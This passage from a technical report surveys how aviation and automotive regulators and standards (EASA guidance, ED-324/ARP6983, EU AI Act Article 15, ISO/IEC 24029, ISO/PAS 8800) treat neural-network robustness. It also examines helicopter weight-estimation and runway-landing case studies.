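The objection is therefore convincing for local proofs whose inputs and radius are unrelated to a hazard. A proof for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 around 1,000 test photographs would support no step in the argument for the braking system. A proof that the camera's measured noise cannot make the network miss a sign in a set of recorded approaches would rule out one common cause of such misses, but only for those approaches.

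## What standards and regulators ask for

A developer who has linked a robustness requirement to a hazard still has to convince a regulator or customer. The five texts below identify which kinds of robustness matter, but the developer must choose the perturbation radius and the pass mark. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, cover aviation. The others are Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks and ISO/PAS 8800 on road vehicles.

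| Text | Legal force | Status in late 2026 | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published, successor proposed | Applicant |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary, though regulators may recognise it | Draft | Applicant, from the system's safety requirements |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Adopted, amended in 2026 | Provider of the system |
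| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Parts 1 and 2 published | User of the standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Published | Vehicle developer |

### Three separate objectives in aviation

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, though EASA does not consider it definitive guidance. The paper lists objectives and, for many of them, the methods that EASA expects to accept.

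Three of the objectives concern small or unusual changes. The proofs in the last column are the closest matches among the methods described earlier.

| Objective | What changes | Possible test | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11: stability of the learning algorithm | Training data, labels, random starting weights | Train several networks and compare them | None, since the verifiers analyse finished networks |
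| LM-12: stability of the trained model | Ordinary input fluctuations, such as sensor noise | Add measured noise to inputs from the whole operational design domain | Local robustness around recorded inputs, or an (ε, δ) limit for the whole domain |
| LM-13: robustness in adverse conditions | Snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, adversarial inputs | Corrupted images, unfamiliar inputs, attacks | Local robustness for any condition that a formula can describe |

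A network can meet LM-12 even if its training is unstable. Suppose retraining changes the example network's output to ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1.1 · ReLU(x1 − x2). At (0.62, 0.5), the output rises from 1.24 to 1.252 and the class changes from A to B. Adding noise to the inputs of either network would not reveal this change, because the test does not compare the two networks.

LM-12 and LM-13 are harder to tell apart because both include edge cases within the operational design domain. For example, light fog could fall under either.

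EASA repeats the last two objectives for the version of the model that runs on the aircraft's computer, but leaves adversarial inputs out of the robustness tests it lists for that version. Another objective requires the applicant to check that conversion and optimisation have preserved the model's properties, and EASA expects this to need formal methods or similar techniques.

EASA considers formal methods promising for adverse conditions but limited to local evaluations, which was a fair description in 2024. Athavale and colleagues have since produced global proofs, though not for networks large enough to process camera images.

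### What may replace the concept paper

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second notice will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain.

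EASA can also write a special condition, which sets requirements for a product with features that existing airworthiness codes do not cover. It drafted one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, after receiving a proposal to embed a deep neural network in a product. A manufacturer could therefore face binding requirements before the general rules are ready.

### The joint aviation standard

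The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, which will describe how to develop aviation systems that contain machine learning. Regulators already accept similar industry standards as a way to show compliance for conventional software.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gives the scope of the first edition. That edition covers only supervised learning models that do not continue to learn after installation. It excludes information security, so it will offer little help with deliberate attacks.

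The draft applies only up to design assurance level C, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. So a developer could not use the first edition for a network at level A or B, where strong evidence of robustness matters most.

The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information is due in June 2027.

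### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, protected against adversarial examples. The Act sets no numerical minimum, but providers must tell the organisations that use their systems what level of accuracy and robustness they tested for.

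High-risk uses include credit scoring. Aircraft and cars have their own safety legislation, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. New aviation rules must still take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements.

Under the original EU AI Act, most rules for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Developers can find their current deadline in the amended Act, since older guides still give the original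 dates.

Much of the technical detail will come from harmonised standards. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is developing these standards, including a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Delays to the standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing later dates.

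### The ISO documents

ISO/IEC 24029 is the most closely related to the methods in the earlier sections. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods for four kinds of property:

- Stability: whether the output stays the same throughout a set of inputs.
- Sensitivity: how much the output varies within the set.
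- Relevance: which inputs affect the output most.
- Reachability: which states a system can reach over several steps.

The ISO series treats stability as one kind of robustness property, whereas EASA uses "stability" for ordinary fluctuations and "robustness" for adverse conditions. Aligning the definitions was one task of EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a research project on approving machine learning. A supplier who claims "robustness" should therefore name the document that defines it.

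ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then assembles evidence that the component meets them. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes its focus as safety over the entire life cycle of AI.

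### A helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed worked example. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews rely on a cautious sum of the weights of the aircraft, fuel, people and cargo. The paper's model estimates the weight during take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. An earlier version appeared in the comparison of number formats above.

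The team followed EASA's concept paper and the draft of ED-324, and assumed design assurance level C. They had to set their own requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight | 2,110 test samples | 1.9% |
| Model explains over 80% of the variation in weight | The same samples | 84.9% |
| Both limits, loosened by 5%, also hold for future flights | 10,000 random resamples of the test errors | Met with 99% confidence |
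| Stability: moving every input by one rounding step changes the output by less than 0.001 | Sampled inputs | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Robustness: no internal value exceeds its permitted range | Interval bounds | Proved |
| The installed model's output matches the trained model's bit for bit | Test samples on nine combinations of hardware and software settings | Identical for eight |

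The ninth combination used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

The robustness proof required a change to the network. Some internal values in the original design could grow without limit, so Valot and colleagues replaced the activation functions with ones that clip values to between 0 and 1. They then used the library auto_LiRPA to calculate interval bounds for each layer. Loose bounds do little harm here, because they only mean reserving a wider range of numbers than necessary.

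The method also makes retraining easier. The team limits the total size of the weights and designs the software to work for any weights within that limit. If the retrained weights are within the limit, the team can leave the code unchanged, but it must still retest accuracy and stability.

### What the helicopter evidence leaves open

The stability requirement is much narrower than EASA's. Suppose a 16-bit integer divides the speed range of 0 to 90 metres per second into 65,535 steps. One step is about 0.0014 metres per second, while a sensor error of 1 metre per second is about 728 steps. If every input moved by 728 steps, the estimate could change by up to 73% of its range without violating the requirement. The result shows that rounding has little effect, but EASA's objective also covers sensor noise.

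The requirement also applies to all inputs, but the evidence comes from samples. Proving the requirement would be harder for this type of network than for a ReLU network, because this type multiplies internal values by each other.

The robustness proof covers every permitted input, but it only rules out numerical overflow. It does not show that the estimate stays accurate if a sensor fails or the helicopter flies in unusual conditions. A set of rules rejects inputs outside the operational design domain. The paper leaves a detector for unusual combinations of inputs to future work. This detector would use unsupervised learning, which the draft of ED-324 does not cover. The paper also does not address the stability of training.

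The code generator has a formal qualification for aviation software, which allowed the team to omit some tests, but the team reports no such qualification for auto_LiRPA. An earlier bug in that library affected average pooling layers, which the weight estimator does not use. A regulator would still need a reason to trust the library's bounds.

### Different evidence for a landing system

The same EASA paper led another team to a different kind of evidence, presented in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a network to locate four reference points on a runway in camera images, then split its internal values into 512 recurring patterns. They called a pattern "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Such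 patterns probably represent the runway rather than the style of the images.

Contentful patterns accounted for 82% of the network's reliance on all patterns. A second network scored 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, so a high score is not evidence of accuracy.

The team also built a monitor that uses about 34 of the patterns to check whether the image contains the information the network needs. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time. The monitor could help reject unsuitable images, but the team did not test whether sensor noise or fog moves the estimated points. Valentin and colleagues list stability across repeated training runs as future work.

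### Requirements on pairs of inputs

None of the requirements above includes monotonicity or individual fairness as a formula. EASA's ethics assessment includes questions about fairness and non-discrimination, but answering them does not require comparing two runs. Article 15 of the AI Act does not require similar applicants to receive similar credit scores, though other parts of the Act and anti-discrimination law address bias.

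Applicants can still write such requirements themselves. The helicopter team's stability requirement is already a 2-safety property. A monotonicity requirement could also suit the weight estimator. All else being equal, a helicopter that needs more engine power should not receive a lower weight estimate.

### Whether the texts should set numbers

The argument for leaving the limits open is that systems differ too much to share one number. For example, a limit of 0.001 on a weight estimate has no meaning for a runway image, nor does a radius of 8/255 for an altitude. EASA (2026) also argued, in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, that the amount of evidence should be proportionate to the risk. Open requirements can also leave room for new methods. If EASA had required only local proofs in 2024, applicants would have less reason to attempt global ones now.

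The risk is that applicants will choose tests they expect to pass. The helicopter study, though a demonstration and not an application for approval, shows how much the choice matters. Its stability and robustness requirements use the same words as EASA's objectives but cover only a small part of them. Applicants may also overestimate what the guidance requires. Christensen and colleagues describe correct output at every point of their grid as an EASA requirement, but the objectives above set no such threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they say their approach exceeds EASA's requirements.

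Regulators could reduce the risk without setting a universal number by requiring applicants to derive each limit from measurements and fix it before testing. For the weight estimator, the radius would be the published error of each sensor, and δ would be the largest weight error the warning system can tolerate. EASA's paper already gives reviewers some grounds to insist on this, because it names sensor noise as an example of the fluctuations a stability test should cover.
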